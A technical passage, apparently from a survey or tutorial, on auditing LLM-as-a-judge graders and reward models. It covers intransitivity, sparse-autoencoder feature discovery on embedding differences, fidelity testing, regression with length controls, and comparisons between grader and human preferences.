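Chawla and colleagues explain the violations by suggesting that a model switches between several rankings, each of them transitive. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seemed to rank Denver 41st of the 50 cities by population in its most common ranking, but third in two others that together accounted for 41% of its choices. Mixtures of several rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single scale did. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one ranking, so switching doesn't explain the violations there. Chawla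 and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could also look like a mixture. None of the tasks involves grading answers to a user's question, so the result is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does in grading.

### Scores that contradict comparisons

A grader's scores for individual answers can conflict with its verdicts when it compares the same answers directly. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had graders mark answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs, using questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. They counted a conflict when the answer with the higher mark didn't win, or when two answers with equal marks didn't tie. GPT-4o's marks and comparisons conflicted on 28.0% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-70B's on 23.3%.

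Coarse marks cause some of these conflicts. Suppose a grader gives one answer a 60% chance of deserving a 4 and a 40% chance of deserving a 5, and gives another answer a 60% chance of deserving a 4 and a 40% chance of deserving a 3. Both get a 4, but their expected marks are 4.4 and 3.6, and the first will probably win a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* uses expected marks on a 100-point scale, which reduced conflicts to 22.6% for GPT-4o and 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, but most of them remained.

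A grader's scores and comparisons conflict more often when the answers are similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions. When the answers came from six models of different strength, GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its comparisons 77.7% of the time. When they all came from one model, agreement fell to 41.5%, which was still the highest of any grader tested. Similar answers often get equal scores, so many of these disagreements probably involve ties rather than reversals. Still, the weights that explain a grader's scores may not explain its comparisons.

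The same experiment shows why it is useful to check what a headline measure of inconsistency includes. Feng and colleagues count how many of a grader's 30 verdicts on six answers would have to change to fit a ranking with ties. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the similar answers, the average was 4.08. But the grader contradicted itself on 25% of the 15 pairs, or 3.75 pairs, when the order of the two answers was swapped, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. That leaves only about 0.33 changes per question for contradictions between different pairs.

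### What a broken assumption does to an audit

Cycle tests compare answers to the same prompt, so they can't show whether a grader weighs features the same way on different prompts. Suppose bullet points raise an answer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points on how-to questions and lower it by 20 points on requests for personal advice. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the average effect is zero, and an audit that measures only the average will miss both effects. The grader could also pass every cycle test. The reward model that favoured lists only in how-to guides is a real example of a preference that depends on the prompt.

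Wedgwood and colleagues have indirect evidence that simple averages miss a lot. They measured how reliably a model could distinguish pairs where the grader chose the first answer from pairs where it chose the second, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Features extracted only from the differences between answers scored 0.61–0.67. Features from neural networks that also saw the prompt and were trained on the verdicts scored 0.81–0.84. Some of the gain may come from the training or from more flexible formulas, so the gain doesn't measure how much the prompt matters.

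Averaging can also create a cycle that isn't present on any prompt. Suppose a grader ranks three models in the order A, B, C on coding prompts, B, C, A on advice and C, A, B on stories. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two-thirds of prompts. A leaderboard that uses A as its baseline will then rank the models C, A, B, while one that uses B will rank them A, B, C.

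Rankings on real leaderboards can depend on the choice of baseline even when there are no cycles between models. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline, although the judge's average verdicts contained no strict cycle. GPT-4-Turbo was also one of the models compared. It won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Gaps of this size can be enough to change the order of closely matched models.

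### Choosing a remedy

For a feature audit, fitting the weights separately for each type of prompt is the most useful remedy, because it can reveal effects that are opposite for different types. But the estimates are less precise, and splitting 27,734 pairs into ten equal groups makes the margin of error in each group about 3.2 times as wide. Some groups will differ by chance, so the analyst should choose the groups before looking at the effects, or confirm any difference on new pairs.

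Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all the results improves a leaderboard. After a correction for length, this method ordered 177 of the 190 pairs of models in Xu and colleagues' experiment the same way as human votes, compared with 173 for a fixed baseline. That is a small gain for ten times as many comparisons. Xu and colleagues also propose choosing opponents close to a new model's estimated strength, which would place it among 20 models with five comparisons instead of about 20.

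Finer scores reduce ties and conflicts, but they don't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. *TrustJudge* also replaces the usual rule of calling a tie when the verdicts from the two answer orders differ. It adds up the grader's probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie across both orders, then picks the outcome with the largest total. For GPT-4o, the share of four-answer sets with a violation fell from 11.7% to 2.8%, while agreement with human-checked labels rose from 78.7% to 81.5%. The agreement measure counted every wrongly called tie as an error, so some of the rise in agreement may come from calling fewer ties.

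Graders can also contradict themselves because they change their criteria from one pair to the next, which a fixed rubric addresses. When Feng and colleagues had the grader write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, contradictions after a swap fell by 16.1%. Reversing verdicts until no cycles remain seems less useful. Gupta and Kumar reversed as few verdicts as possible, and this changed the order of at most one of the 28 pairs of systems, sometimes towards the human ranking and sometimes away from it. For developers who train their own graders, *ELSPR* (2025) proposes filtering intransitive preferences out of the training data.

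Analysts can also use a model that allows cycles. One version gives each answer two extra numbers, x and y, besides its score:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + x(A)y(B) − y(A)x(B)).

If three answers have equal scores and their x and y values place them evenly around a circle of radius 1, they form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. The separate score is still needed for a fourth answer to beat all three. Without it, an answer can beat three others only if those three lie within the same half of the circle, where they can't form a cycle.

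*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested such models on artificial data in which one answer beat three others that formed a cycle. A single scale could get at most five of the six pairs right. The paper's own model, HRC, learned the cycles and reached higher final accuracy than an earlier general preference model, which missed them when it had only two numbers per answer. But the researchers built the cycles into the data, so the test doesn't show that real graders need such a model. Strict cycles are rare in most of the experiments on real graders, so the extra numbers are worth fitting only where cycles persist after repeated grading with the answers in both orders.

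## Finding candidate features from text embeddings

Once the verdicts have passed the consistency checks, the analyst needs a list of features to compare them with. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) showed in *What's in My Human Feedback?* how to get this list from the answers themselves. A small neural network learns the main ways in which pairs of answers differ, and a language model describes each difference in words. They used the method to study human choices, and Wedgwood and colleagues later applied it to LLM graders.

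### Turning a pair of answers into a few numbers

The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Both research teams used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which outputs 1,536 numbers. A person can't interpret these numbers directly, because no single one stands for a feature such as politeness or bullet points.

The analyst then subtracts one embedding from the other, d = e(A) − e(B), which cancels out much of what the answers share, such as their topic. Movva and colleagues also tried putting the two embeddings side by side instead, but this predicted people's choices less well.

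Next, the analyst trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into a set of intermediate values and then tries to rebuild the input from them:

z = keep_largest(W_enc(d − b_pre) + b_enc)

d̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of 32 feature values and d̂ is the rebuilt difference. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average squared error, ‖d − d̂‖², and doesn't use the verdicts.

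The keep_largest step makes the autoencoder sparse. In a batch of 100 pairs, it keeps the 400 largest feature values by magnitude and sets the rest to zero. A pair of very different answers can therefore have more than four active features, and a pair of nearly identical answers may have none. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking and leaves about four features active per pair.

Without the sparsity rule, the network could spread every difference over all 32 values, and none of them would need to match anything a person could name. When it can use only about four values per pair, the network usually rebuilds the input best if each value represents a common difference, such as one answer having a list and the other not. Researchers have observed this tendency, but it isn't guaranteed. Across the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, about 12 of the 32 features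 had no usable description.

Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive feature values. Movva and colleagues also allow negative ones, so a positive value means answer A has more of a property and a negative value means answer B does. When they allowed only positive values, the autoencoder learned many properties twice, once for each answer. They also train the autoencoder to reduce a second error, the error in rebuilding d from only the first eight features. Those eight then tend to capture broad differences, while the other 24 add detail.

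Thirty-two features is very few for this technique, which researchers more often use with tens of thousands. On Community Alignment, one of the datasets of human choices, raising the total from 32 to 128 increased the number of distinct, describable features from 24 to 72. But their share of the total fell from 75% to 56%, and across all the datasets the larger autoencoders were no better at predicting choices. An analyst who wants as many candidate features as possible might still prefer 128.

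### One pair, step by step

Suppose a user asks how to train for a first 10-kilometre race. Answer A is a week-by-week plan, and answer B is a friendly paragraph about enjoying the process. To keep the arithmetic short, let the embeddings have three numbers each:

e(A) = (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) and e(B) = (0.3, 0.5, 0.4), so d = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1).

Suppose the autoencoder has three features, each copying one of these numbers. (A real feature is a weighted sum of all 1,536 numbers.) If the sparsity rule keeps two values for this pair, z = (0.4, −0.2, 0). The rebuilt difference is also (0.4, −0.2, 0), and the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01.

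To name feature 1, the analyst picks five pairs in which it is strongly active, shows them to a language model and asks how the two answers in each pair differ. Suppose the reply is "gives concrete steps instead of general encouragement" for feature 1 and "uses a warm, personal tone" for feature 2. The value of −0.2 for feature 2 then means that answer B is warmer.

The fidelity test checks whether such a description fits pairs that the language model hasn't seen. Another language model reads the description and a new pair, but not the feature's value, and picks the answer that fits the description better. The analyst records +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's values. If feature 1 has values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5 on five new pairs, and the labels are +1, +1, 0, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0.95. A description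 such as "mentions running" would fit both answers or neither in most pairs, so its fidelity would be near zero and the analyst would discard it.

The pair about the race is now one row in a table, with 0.4 for concrete steps, −0.2 for warmth, and the grader's verdict. With thousands of rows, the analyst can use regression to estimate how much each feature affects the verdict.

### How much a passed test proves

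Movva and colleagues generate five descriptions per feature, test each on 300 new pairs and keep the best. They accept it if its fidelity, meaning its correlation with the feature's values, is statistically significant after a correction for the number of features. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a fidelity of about 0.18 is enough to pass, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in the feature's values. The average fidelity was 0.33, which accounts for about 11%. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because the labels take only three values. Still, passing the test is stronger evidence that a description is related to the feature than that it captures the feature fully. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise reading pairs with a range of feature values.

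Wedgwood and colleagues use a more lenient test. They write one description of a feature from the five pairs with the most extreme values, then check it on 100 other pairs in which the feature is also strongly active, which are the easiest to label. But they estimate the feature's effect on verdicts from every pair in which it is active at all, including weak cases that the test didn't cover.

Both tests also leave out pairs in which the feature is zero, so they can't detect whether a "warm tone" feature misses half of the pairs where one answer is warmer. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this kind of failure in autoencoders trained on the internal activations of language models. They had a language model write ten new texts resembling each feature's known examples, then counted how many activated the feature. Of the 1,347 features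 in one large autoencoder that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. The texts that failed to activate their feature were still good imitations. Human raters judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of actual examples.

Most features passed, and the problem got worse as autoencoders got larger, which is mildly encouraging for one with 32 features. But the same rates may not hold for embedding differences. It is safer to have a language model label all the pairs using the feature's description, and to use those labels instead of the feature values. Movva and colleagues did this for 10,000 pairs per dataset to compare the same preference across datasets.

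### Features that vary and features that predict

The autoencoder is trained without verdicts, so its features show only how the answers in a dataset differ. Movva and colleagues call these features measurable preferences, because a preference about a property can be measured only if the property varies within pairs. An analyst can therefore check which preferences a dataset can measure before collecting any verdicts. Expressed preferences are the features that also predict which answer people chose.

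Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were both told to start conversations about values, but the datasets yielded different kinds of features. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, and its features mostly concern tone, refusals and whether the model states an opinion. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model, which wrote four at a time and was instructed to make them reflect diverse values. Its features concern content, such as sustainability, or practical steps as opposed to advice about mindset. Auditing a grader on PRISM alone would therefore probably reveal little about whether it prefers content such as eco-friendly travel tips.

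Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the features predict human choices. AUC is the probability that the model gives the first answer a higher chance of winning in a pair where that answer won than in one where it lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Averaged over five datasets, the sparse features scored 0.672. A reward model that they trained on the same choices scored 0.766, which they treat as an estimate of the best achievable score. Averaged across the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

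The results behind that average vary widely by dataset. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so a handful of nameable differences predicted votes nearly as well as a trained network. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices about helpful and harmless answers, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789.

A simple regression on the full embedding differences averaged 0.703 on the same five datasets, so about two-thirds of the gap between 0.672 and 0.766 is present before the autoencoder reduces 1,536 numbers to about four. A better autoencoder could recover at most the remaining third, unless it worked from richer embeddings or the analyst used a more flexible formula.

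The researchers also compared the features with written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators gave for their choices, which the method never used. A language model judged that the explanation mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The high rate for inactive features suggests that many descriptions are broad enough to match almost any explanation, so the 27-point difference is more informative than the 60.4%. The check also ignored direction, so an annotator who liked a list would count as a match for a feature about avoiding lists. The results are therefore evidence that the features capture things people notice, but weaker evidence about what decided their choices.

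Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 of the strongest features. By their median ratings, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with another embedding model and with a different random starting point. They report that most features had a close match in the new run, but they give only a few examples of matched descriptions and no overall score.

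### Features people can describe against features that predict

Wedgwood and colleagues replaced the human choices with the verdicts of three graders. Movva and colleagues had trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset. A grader stays the same across datasets, so Wedgwood and colleagues could train a single autoencoder on all three of their general datasets. They compared it with four other ways of getting 32 features.

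| Source of the 32 features | Describable features | AUC, gpt-5.1 | AUC, claude-sonnet-4.5 | AUC, gemini-3-flash-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components of the differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, 32 most predictive features of 128 | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Principal components of a network trained on verdicts | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
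| Sparse autoencoder on a network trained on verdicts | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Principal component analysis is an older technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. It doesn't enforce sparsity, so nearly every pair gets a nonzero value on every component, and each component tends to mix several properties. On the same embedding differences, the sparse autoencoder produced more than four times as many describable features, and its AUC was only 0.01 to 0.02 lower. Movva and colleagues found a similar gap on human data, where the autoencoder averaged 19.6 describable features and principal components averaged 4.9.

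The last two methods start from a network that learns to predict the grader's verdicts. It computes a score for an answer from the embeddings of the prompt and that answer, and learns to score the grader's choice higher. The features come from the 32 values it computes just before the score. These values only have to be useful for prediction, so they can mix tone, detail and topic. That is probably why so few of them match a short description, even after a sparse autoencoder has processed them.

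Wedgwood and colleagues conclude from the higher AUC that the relation between embedding differences and verdicts isn't a simple weighted sum. They may be right, but the prompt and the training on verdicts may also explain part of the gain. On human choices, Movva and colleagues raised the average AUC of a simple regression only from 0.717 to 0.726 by adding information about the prompt, although on HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674. The AUC of 0.81 may also be too high. Wedgwood and colleagues describe one 80/20 split of the data for training the network and another for measuring AUC, without stating that the two are the same. If they differ, the network was trained on some of the test pairs.

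Taken at face value, 0.81 means that gpt-5.1's verdicts are much more predictable than the describable features suggest. The autoencoder on the differences scores 0.11 above guessing, where at least 0.31 is possible, so it captures about 35% of the predictable part. For the other two graders the share is 44–47%. Even these shares overstate how much the descriptions explain, because the AUC counts all 32 features, including the 14 that nobody could describe.

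A low AUC doesn't make an individual finding wrong. Suppose a feature is active in only 10% of pairs and correctly predicts the winner in 60% of those. An analyst would want to know about a preference of that size, but alone it would raise AUC only from 0.50 to about 0.52. The bigger concern is that the list may miss stronger preferences than any it contains. Some of these could also be correlated with listed features and distort their estimated effects.

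For an audit, the autoencoder on the differences is the best of the five, since a feature that nobody can describe can't be judged fair or unfair. The supervised network is still useful for finding what the describable features miss. An analyst could collect and read the pairs where the network predicts the verdict confidently and correctly but those features don't.

### What the method can miss

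Text embeddings capture correctness poorly. In the bookshop problem that GPT-4 misgraded, the right total was $280 and the wrong one $295. Two answers that differ only in that number would have almost the same embedding, so the autoencoder would have almost no difference to reconstruct. Movva and colleagues give this weakness as one reason for removing prompts with objectively correct answers, though they assume it rather than measure it. The remaining prompts, such as requests for travel or legal advice, can still get answers that contain mistakes. If careless answers tend to be both chatty and wrong, a grader that penalises only the mistakes will appear to be biased against chattiness.

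This method can't find features that don't vary in the data. It would have missed the preference for three spaces between words that Wang and colleagues found in a reward model, because hardly anyone writes answers that way. Rare features are nearly as hard to find. A word like "goblin" that occurs in one pair in a thousand adds very little to the average error, so using one of the 32 features for it would barely reduce that error.

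Even when the method finds a feature, the feature's description can be misleading. On Community Alignment, people strongly disfavoured answers that emphasised sustainability, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For example, one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got advice on renting clothes to help the environment. People probably rejected these answers because they were irrelevant, which is missing from the description.

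Other descriptions combine several properties. The most favoured feature on Community Alignment was described as giving practical suggestions and not turning the question into an ethical or systemic critique, so the analyst can't tell which of these people liked. On Reddit data, a feature described as long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes had an estimated effect of +29 percentage points, while one described as detailed explanations in several sentences had an estimated effect of −10, so at least one of these descriptions must leave out whatever made the difference.

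### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Researchers first applied sparse autoencoders to language models to study the models' internal activations, and the technique has since disappointed many of them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested it on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained simple classifiers either directly on a language model's activations or on features an autoencoder had extracted from them. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. With plenty of training data, they picked the autoencoder version on 14 tasks, and including it among the options slightly lowered average performance. It gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or unbalanced, and classifiers trained directly on activations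 did better when some labels were wrong. The autoencoder version also often did worse on text unlike the training data.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results from Wu and colleagues, who tested 500 concepts and found that prompting a language model detected them better than an autoencoder did. It also reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to give autoencoders lower priority.

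Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern a different task from auditing. In each task where autoencoders failed, the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to detect it or make a model express it. An autoencoder's features can't contain more information than the activations they come from, so a classifier gains little from them. In an audit, the analyst doesn't know the concept and wants a list of possibilities. Mistakes also do less damage in an audit, because once a feature has a description, the analyst can label the data directly and stop using the autoencoder. Peng and colleagues concede that autoencoders may still prove useful for known concepts. They aren't neutral, since two of the five also worked on *What's in My Human Feedback?*.

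Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give separate evidence that autoencoders are useful for discovery in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a ready-made autoencoder with 65,536 features to compare the answers of different chatbots. This revealed larger differences than asking language models to compare the answers, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. They also hid ten texts with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary texts. The autoencoder recovered the combinations, while a language model found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts. Neel Nanda co-wrote both this paper and the critical one by Kantamneni and colleagues, which fits the view that the two sets of results are compatible.

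None of these discovery tests involved explaining a grader's verdicts. The closest one used human choices. Movva and colleagues found that 43 of their method's top 50 features predicted those choices, compared with 28 of 50 for a method that asks a language model to propose principles. Using autoencoders to suggest features is therefore fairly well supported. There is less support for measuring effects with the autoencoder's own feature values, as Wedgwood and colleagues do, because the concept is already known by that stage and the negative results suggest that direct labels would be more reliable.

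### Autoencoders inside a reward model

An analyst who has a reward model's weights can train an autoencoder on the model's internal activations instead of on another model's embeddings. The features then come from the computation that produces the score. The analyst can set one feature to zero, run the rest of the model and see how the score changes. This test isn't possible with another model's embeddings. Kantamneni and colleagues list the discovery of misaligned features in a preference model among the few practical successes of autoencoders, but note that each of these successes rests on a single detailed example.

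Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, go further and build the autoencoder into the reward model. They train it on activations from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model as it reads general web text, freeze its encoder and discard all the later layers. They then train the earlier layers and a set of weights w on human preference data, so that an answer's score is

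score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M.

Analysts otherwise have to estimate this weighted sum of features, but here it is exact. It leaves nothing unexplained, unlike the estimate for gpt-5.1, whose AUC of 0.61 means that it misses most of that model's predictable behaviour. A developer can also reduce a feature's weight to weaken an unwanted preference, and Zhang and colleagues report better performance than conventional reward models.

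The sum is harder to interpret than it looks. For a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the published settings give 65,536 features, with up to 192 active for each answer. GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions from examples, so they can be as partial as those of embedding features. Each feature also describes a single answer rather than the difference between two, so many features capture the topic. For example, one with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming. Both answers to a coding question will often contain these, so the feature's effect largely cancels out when the analyst compares them.

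The design also explains only the new reward model it creates. A developer who wants to know why an existing reward model scores certain answers higher would have to train an autoencoder on that model's activations. An outside analyst can't do this for gpt-5.1 or claude-sonnet-4.5, whose activations aren't public. The embedding method can be used on those graders because it needs only the answers and the verdicts.

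## Estimating how much each feature moves the verdict

Once the features have descriptions, Movva et al. and Wedgwood et al. use regression to estimate how strongly each one predicts the choice. The same calculation works for human choices and for a grader's verdicts, so an analyst with both for the same pairs can compare them feature by feature.

### The regression and the win-rate difference

For each feature in turn, the analyst fits

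P(A wins) = sigmoid(a + b·D + c·x).

D is 1 if answer A has more of the feature and 0 if answer B does. The analysis excludes pairs in which the feature is inactive. The control variable x is the difference in word count, A minus B, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the original standard deviation is 150 words, x = 1 means A is about 150 words longer than B. Fitting finds the values of a, b and c that make the observed verdicts most likely.

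The coefficient b sits inside the sigmoid, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. To get one, the analyst computes A's predicted chance of winning in each pair with D = 1, subtracts the chance with D = 0, leaves x at its real value and averages the results:

win-rate difference = average of [sigmoid(a + b + c·x) − sigmoid(a + c·x)].

With a = −0.3, b = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the calculation looks like this:

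| Length difference x | A's chance if B has the feature | A's chance if A has the feature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (A shorter) | 31.0% | 45.0% | 14.0 points |
| 0 | 42.6% | 57.4% | 14.9 points |
| 1 (A longer) | 55.0% | 69.0% | 14.0 points |

If the three lengths are equally common, the win-rate difference is about 14 points. This difference is between cases where A has the feature and cases where B has it, so it is about twice the feature's advantage over an even split. In the middle row, the answer with the feature wins 57.4% of the time, not the 64.9% you would get by adding the whole difference to 50%.

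The win-rate difference can also vary between datasets even when the grader's b is the same. At x = 4, where length already makes A likely to win, the same b raises A's chance of winning only from 84.6% to 90.9%, or 6.3 points.

The intercept a can be used to check for position bias. If the grader ignores position, swapping the answers should swap their chances of winning, so a should be about −b/2, as it is here. An a well above −b/2 means the grader favours whichever answer is listed as A.

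D records which answer has more of the feature but not how much more, so a barely warmer answer counts the same as a much warmer one. The autoencoder is also most likely to misjudge which answer has more of the feature when the difference is small. If D is wrong at random in 15% of pairs, a true difference of 20 points is measured as 14.

### How precise the estimates are

In the audit by Wedgwood and colleagues, an average of four of the 32 features are active in each pair, so the average feature is active in about one pair in eight, or roughly 3,500 of the 27,734 pairs. When verdicts are close to evenly split, the standard error of a win-rate difference is about 1/√n, or 1.7 percentage points for 3,500 pairs. For a feature active in only 1% of pairs, the standard error is about 6 points.

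Wedgwood and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the pairs, with replacement, then refit the regression and recompute the win-rate difference. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as a 90% interval. For a feature active in 3,500 pairs, the interval would extend about 2.8 points either side of the estimate. It accounts for chance variation in which pairs were sampled, but not for a misleading feature description or a different mix of prompts.

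A 90% interval misses the true value 10% of the time. If none of 32 features had any effect, about three of the intervals would still exclude zero, and the analyst would report preferences that don't exist. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Movva and colleagues had 22 describable features on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous chatbots, so they required p < 0.05/22, or about 0.0023, and seven features passed. With 32 tests, the correction requires an estimate to be about 3.2 standard errors from zero, which is 5.4 points for a feature active in 3,500 pairs.

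On Community Alignment, the largest dataset in the study, 29 of 31 features passed. With enough pairs, even a 2-point effect becomes significant, so this doesn't necessarily mean that its annotators had more preferences than LMArena's voters. The size of a feature's effect therefore matters as well as whether the feature passes. The largest of many estimates also tend to be too large because they are partly the result of luck, so they are worth estimating again on new pairs.

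To claim that a grader differs from people, the analyst has to test the difference between their effects, not just show that one is significant and the other isn't. Since both judged the same pairs, the analyst can compute both win-rate differences and the gap between them from each bootstrap sample. If the grader and people agree on 70% of pairs, the gap for a typical feature would have a 90% margin of about 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 if they had judged separate sets of pairs.

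### What controlling for length does

A grader might judge only by length and pick the longer answer 60% of the time. If the answer with more examples is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, it wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time. A regression that leaves out length would then show a 12-point preference for examples (56% against 44%), which disappears when the analyst holds length fixed.

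Whether zero is the right estimate depends on why examples and length go together. If wordy models just happen to use examples, length is a confounder, and controlling for it corrects the estimate. But if the examples are what make the answers longer, training a model to add them really will make it win more comparisons, and controlling for length removes that whole effect from the estimate. The data could be identical in both cases, so the analyst can't use a statistical test on them to decide which estimate to use.

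Controlling for length can also create a preference that isn't there. If two answers both have 200 words and one spends 30 of them on pleasantries, it has only 170 left for content. A grader that rewards content and ignores pleasantries will tend to choose the other answer, and the regression will show a dislike of pleasantries. On LMArena, Movva and colleagues estimate an effect of +5 points for answers that skip pleasantries and commentary about the answer itself. Some or all of that effect could come from the length control.

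The length term c·x also treats every extra 100 words alike, whether they lengthen an answer from 50 words to 150 or from 900 to 1,000. If extra words affect the verdict less in long answers, the term misses part of the length effect, and the regression credits that part to features that accompany length. Movva and colleagues call the control optional and note that without it, features resembling length show up as preferences. Reporting results with and without the control takes almost no extra work. If a feature's estimated effect differs greatly between the two, the feature is entangled with length, and the analyst needs other evidence to separate them.

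### Why the estimates are only correlations

Each regression includes only one feature and length, so a feature's estimated effect can include the effects of other traits that occur with it. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure their features cause people's choices.

To check how much the features overlap, they put the ten strongest from each of five datasets into a joint regression per dataset, and 47 of the 50 remained significant. LMArena voters showed a 14-point bias against answers that avoided sexual content, which could have reflected a dislike of refusals. But the effect persisted when they controlled for the refusal feature, and it didn't change when they removed the 8.8% of pairs in which an answer explicitly refused.

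Such checks only account for features the analyst has measured. An unmeasured feature, such as the quality of the advice, can still explain the result. Rewriting an answer to change one feature tests causation more directly.

Even when a regression can't establish why people chose as they did, the correlations it finds can matter, because a reward model trained on those choices may learn them. Movva and colleagues reversed the preference labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in the benchmark RewardBench 2 was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for the base model and 25% for guessing. Accuracy on the other questions stayed within the margin of error.

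### What people prefer

These are some of the effects that Movva and colleagues found in human choices, all with length held fixed:

| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate difference |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting: headings, lists, bold | +19 |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Concrete suggestions, no ethical or systemic critique | +36 |
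| Community Alignment | Narrative prose instead of lists | −48 |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

By the rule of halving, an LMArena answer with Markdown wins roughly 60% of the time against an equally long answer without it, and a refusal wins roughly 35% of the time.

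The human baseline for refusals depends heavily on whose preferences the analyst uses. When Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs, they found that the refusals with the largest feature values were correct responses to toxic requests, while the rival answer often supplied unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer, whereas HH-RLHF annotators tended to prefer refusals. Preferences about tone also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chances on Reddit and LMArena but lowered them on HH-RLHF. An informal tone did well on LMArena, but it was the most disliked on PRISM of the features compared across datasets.

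Annotators within one dataset also disagree. On Community Alignment, prose without lists was the most disliked feature, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A grader that always chose lists would match the average preference but go against nearly a fifth of annotators.

In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart propose a hierarchical regression that covers several domains, a compromise between pooling them and fitting each one separately. Hierarchical models generally estimate a shared effect for each feature plus an adjustment for each domain, and keep the adjustment small unless the data support a larger one. The paper uses a language model to find the features, and its method applies to people, prompted graders and reward models.

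### Where graders differ from people

Wedgwood and colleagues found that, on their general data, gpt-5.1 agreed with the human choice in 70.0% of pairs, claude-sonnet-4.5 in 68.0% and gemini-3-flash-preview in 70.5%. The graders agreed with each other more often, about 82% of the time.

Noise alone could produce these figures, even if the graders share no tastes that people lack. If graders and people all had the same underlying preference in each pair, but a grader's verdict departed from it at random 10% of the time and a person's choice 25% of the time, two graders would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. A grader and a person would agree on 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%, and two people on 62.5%, which is plausible. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), whose 288 participants compared arguments, pairs of people agreed only 56.0% of the time, while a language-model grader matched the majority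 vote 72.0% of the time. On MT-Bench, human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

Noise shrinks measured preferences, so it also distorts the comparison of features. In the same imaginary case, a shared 20-point preference would look 6 points stronger in the graders than in people, and the analyst would report a bias that doesn't exist. A grader's preference is therefore weak evidence of bias when people have the same preference less strongly. It is better evidence when people prefer the opposite, because noise is a less likely explanation for that.

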